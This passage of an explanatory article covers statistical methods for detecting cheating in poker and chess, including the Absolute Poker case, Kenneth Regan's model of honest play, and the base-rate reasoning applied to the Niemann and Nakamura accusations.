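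At a second site, Absolute Poker, the decisive evidence was a leaked internal file. The Register's *Absolute Poker probed for insider cheating* (2007) describes the file, which covered a tournament in which an account called Potripper seemed to know its opponents' cards. The file showed that someone with an Absolute Poker internet address had watched the game. According to *Absolute Poker scandal*, a forum retelling, it also contained every player's hidden cards and showed that the observer had followed Potripper from about two minutes after the start until the end.

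If that account is accurate, the file gave investigators evidence that winnings could not provide. They could compare Potripper's bets with cards that an honest player could not have seen, and see how information about those cards might have reached Potripper.

The case also shows why records held by a suspect can't be trusted. Computerworld reported that the regulator found the cheating had lasted six weeks and that Absolute Poker's managers and administrators had deleted important gaming logs. The regulator fined the company $500,000.

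### A model of honest chess moves

Chess programs, or *engines*, play far better than any human, so a player who secretly consults one gains a large advantage. To detect this, investigators compare the player's moves with an engine's. A high rate of agreement isn't suspicious in itself, because strong players often find the best move and some positions have only one sensible move.

This problem arose at the 2006 World Championship, when Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of using an engine. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international chess master, examined the claim. According to ChessBase, he confirmed that more than 80% of Kramnik's moves in one game matched an engine's, but showed that many of them were forced and that the match rate was normal when those were excluded. Regan himself told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI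 has transformed human play* (2022) that he mostly failed to reproduce the accusers' figures, and that their tool was strongly biased towards finding cheating.

Regan later built a model of honest play, which he describes in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022). The model uses a player's rating to assign a probability to each legal move in a position. Its main parameters represent strategic judgement and the ability to avoid tactical mistakes, and Regan fitted them to in-person games from 2010 to 2019. According to Oxera's *Computer move?*, the international chess federation, FIDE, uses his method.

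For a set of games, the model predicts how many times the player should choose the engine's top-rated move and how much value, by the engine's evaluation, the player should lose by choosing other moves. Regan expresses the gap between the actual and predicted totals as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations from the total expected of an honest player with the same rating. He lowers the score by 10–15% because the moves within a game are not independent.

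The baseline is accurate only if the player's rating is accurate. During the pandemic, official ratings did not change while young players kept improving, so their honest play would have looked suspiciously good compared with their old ratings. Regan had to estimate their real progress separately.

He also estimates ratings directly from moves, but an estimate from one tournament is rough. In an example from *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Anatoly Karpov's estimated rating is 2625, plus or minus 155 points. Karpov's official rating of 2705 is well within that range.

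### Why help on a few moves is hard to detect

A strong player may need an engine only once or twice in a game. Suppose honest players choose the engine's favourite move in 55% of positions, and an investigator counts matches over 30 moves per game. Each move taken from the engine then adds an average of only 0.45 matches:

| Engine moves per game | Average z-score after nine games | Games until the average z-score reaches 5 |
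|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | about 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 920 |

The investigator can detect the cheat in fewer games by looking only at difficult positions. Suppose each game has five positions in which an honest player of this strength finds the best move 20% of the time, and the cheat uses the engine in one of them. Counting matches in those five positions gives an average z-score of 5 after about 31 games, compared with about 290 if the investigator counts all 30 moves. The investigator has to choose the positions by a rule fixed in advance, because choosing them after seeing which brilliant moves the player found would make honest players look guilty.

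Neural networks might detect subtler patterns, and *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) mentions neural classifiers among recent methods. Regan says he accepted lower sensitivity to keep his model explainable and robust, because neural methods have proved brittle. A player facing a ban can challenge the assumptions of an explainable model.

### The Niemann dispute

In September 2022, the world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis and withdrew. Later that month he resigned an online game against Niemann after one move, then publicly accused him of cheating. The organisers had asked Regan to examine Niemann's play. Time reported that Regan found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating but did not claim to have exonerated him.

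Chess.com published its own report that October, alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, far more than he had admitted. Chess.com said it had no direct evidence that he cheated in the game against Carlsen or in other in-person games.

These findings are consistent, because the allegation of extensive cheating concerned online games and Regan's result concerned in-person play. Online cheating would make an investigator more suspicious of a player's other games, but it can't prove that he cheated in them. Regan's result is strong evidence against constant engine help but weak evidence against help on one move per game. Niemann sued Carlsen and others for defamation, as the blog post *FIDE: Advanced Cheat Detection Algorithms* recounts, and the parties settled in 2023.

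### How many flagged players are innocent

The probability that a flagged player is guilty depends on the *base rate*, the share of players who cheat, as well as on the test's false-alarm rate. Suppose investigators test 10,000 players, of whom 100 cheat, and the test catches 80% of cheats and falsely flags 1 in 1,000 honest players. It flags 80 cheats and about 10 of the 9,900 honest players, so a flagged player is guilty with a probability of about 89%, not 99.9%. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100, the test flags 99 honest players, and more than half of the flagged players are innocent.

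The table shows the share of flagged players who are innocent, with detection held at 80%. The last column uses a z-score threshold of 4, which an honest player passes about once in 31,600 tests:

| Cheats among 10,000 players | False alarms 1 in 100 | False alarms 1 in 1,000 | False alarms 1 in 31,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 93% | 56% | 4% |
| 1 | 99% | 93% | 28% |

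A test that counts wins needs only about 54% more rounds to lower its false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 while keeping the same detection rate.

Investigators can also retest flagged players on new games. With 100 cheats and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, a second test of the same quality would leave 64 cheats and about one innocent player. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. A fast-improving junior whose rating is too low, for example, is likely to be flagged both times.

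Regan applies the same reasoning to his z-scores. He estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 online. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a z-score of 4 gives odds of only about 3 to 1 that the player cheated. Online, with a base rate of 1 in 100, he puts the odds for the same score at about 300 to 1. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* therefore calls for a z-score above 5, or perhaps 4.5 or 4.75, when there is no other evidence. Regan accepts much lower scores when officials find a phone on the player.

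He also argues that these odds hold even if the test catches only a tenth of cheats. That would require the test to flag a tenth as many honest players too, but the z-score threshold sets the share of honest players flagged, regardless of how many cheats the test catches. If 600 of 30,000 online players cheat and the test catches them all, a threshold of 4 flags those 600 and about one honest player. If every cheat instead used the engine for three moves per game, only two or three would reach the threshold after nine games, and the test would still flag about one honest player.

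### Testing many players and choosing the best streak

Testing many players produces some high scores by chance. In a tournament of 500 honest players, the probability that at least one has a z-score of 3 or more is about 49%, even though the probability for any particular player is 1 in 741. Regan calls this the *look-elsewhere effect*. He counts the other players investigators could have tested, including those at other events.

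The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of accusing even one innocent player among 10,000 below 5%, investigators can set each test's false-alarm rate at 1 in 200,000, a z-score of about 4.4. At that threshold, a test that counts wins requires about four and a half times as many rounds to reach an 80% detection rate as a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

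The same problem arises when investigators choose among many stretches of one player's games. In November 2023, Kramnik questioned an online run in which Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 games. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) used the average rating gap to estimate that Nakamura had an 89% chance of winning each game. Under that estimate, the probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is 2.9%.

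Maharaj and colleagues point out that this is the probability of the streak if Nakamura was honest, and that treating it as the probability that he was honest is the *prosecutor's fallacy*. They combine the streak's probability with former world champion Viswanathan Anand's remark that about 1 in 10,000 online players cheat, and conclude that there is a 99.6% probability that Nakamura was innocent.

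That figure depends heavily on the base rate. Their formula gives 93.5% if 1 player in 500 cheats, but would give only 58% at 1 in 50, Regan's upper estimate for online chess. The 1-in-50 rate is probably far too high for an elite player with a reputation to lose. The formula also assumes a cheat is certain to produce such a streak, which makes the streak look more incriminating than it is.

Nakamura's defence was that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this argument because, under the *likelihood principle*, the reason someone stopped collecting data doesn't affect what the data show. But Kramnik selected the games from a finished record, and the principle doesn't justify ignoring the rest. If Nakamura had an 89% chance of winning each of 3,500 games, and the games are divided into 76 separate blocks of 46, the probability that at least one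 block contains 45 or more wins is about 93%. Counting overlapping stretches makes such a streak even more likely, so an honest player of his strength would almost certainly have had one.
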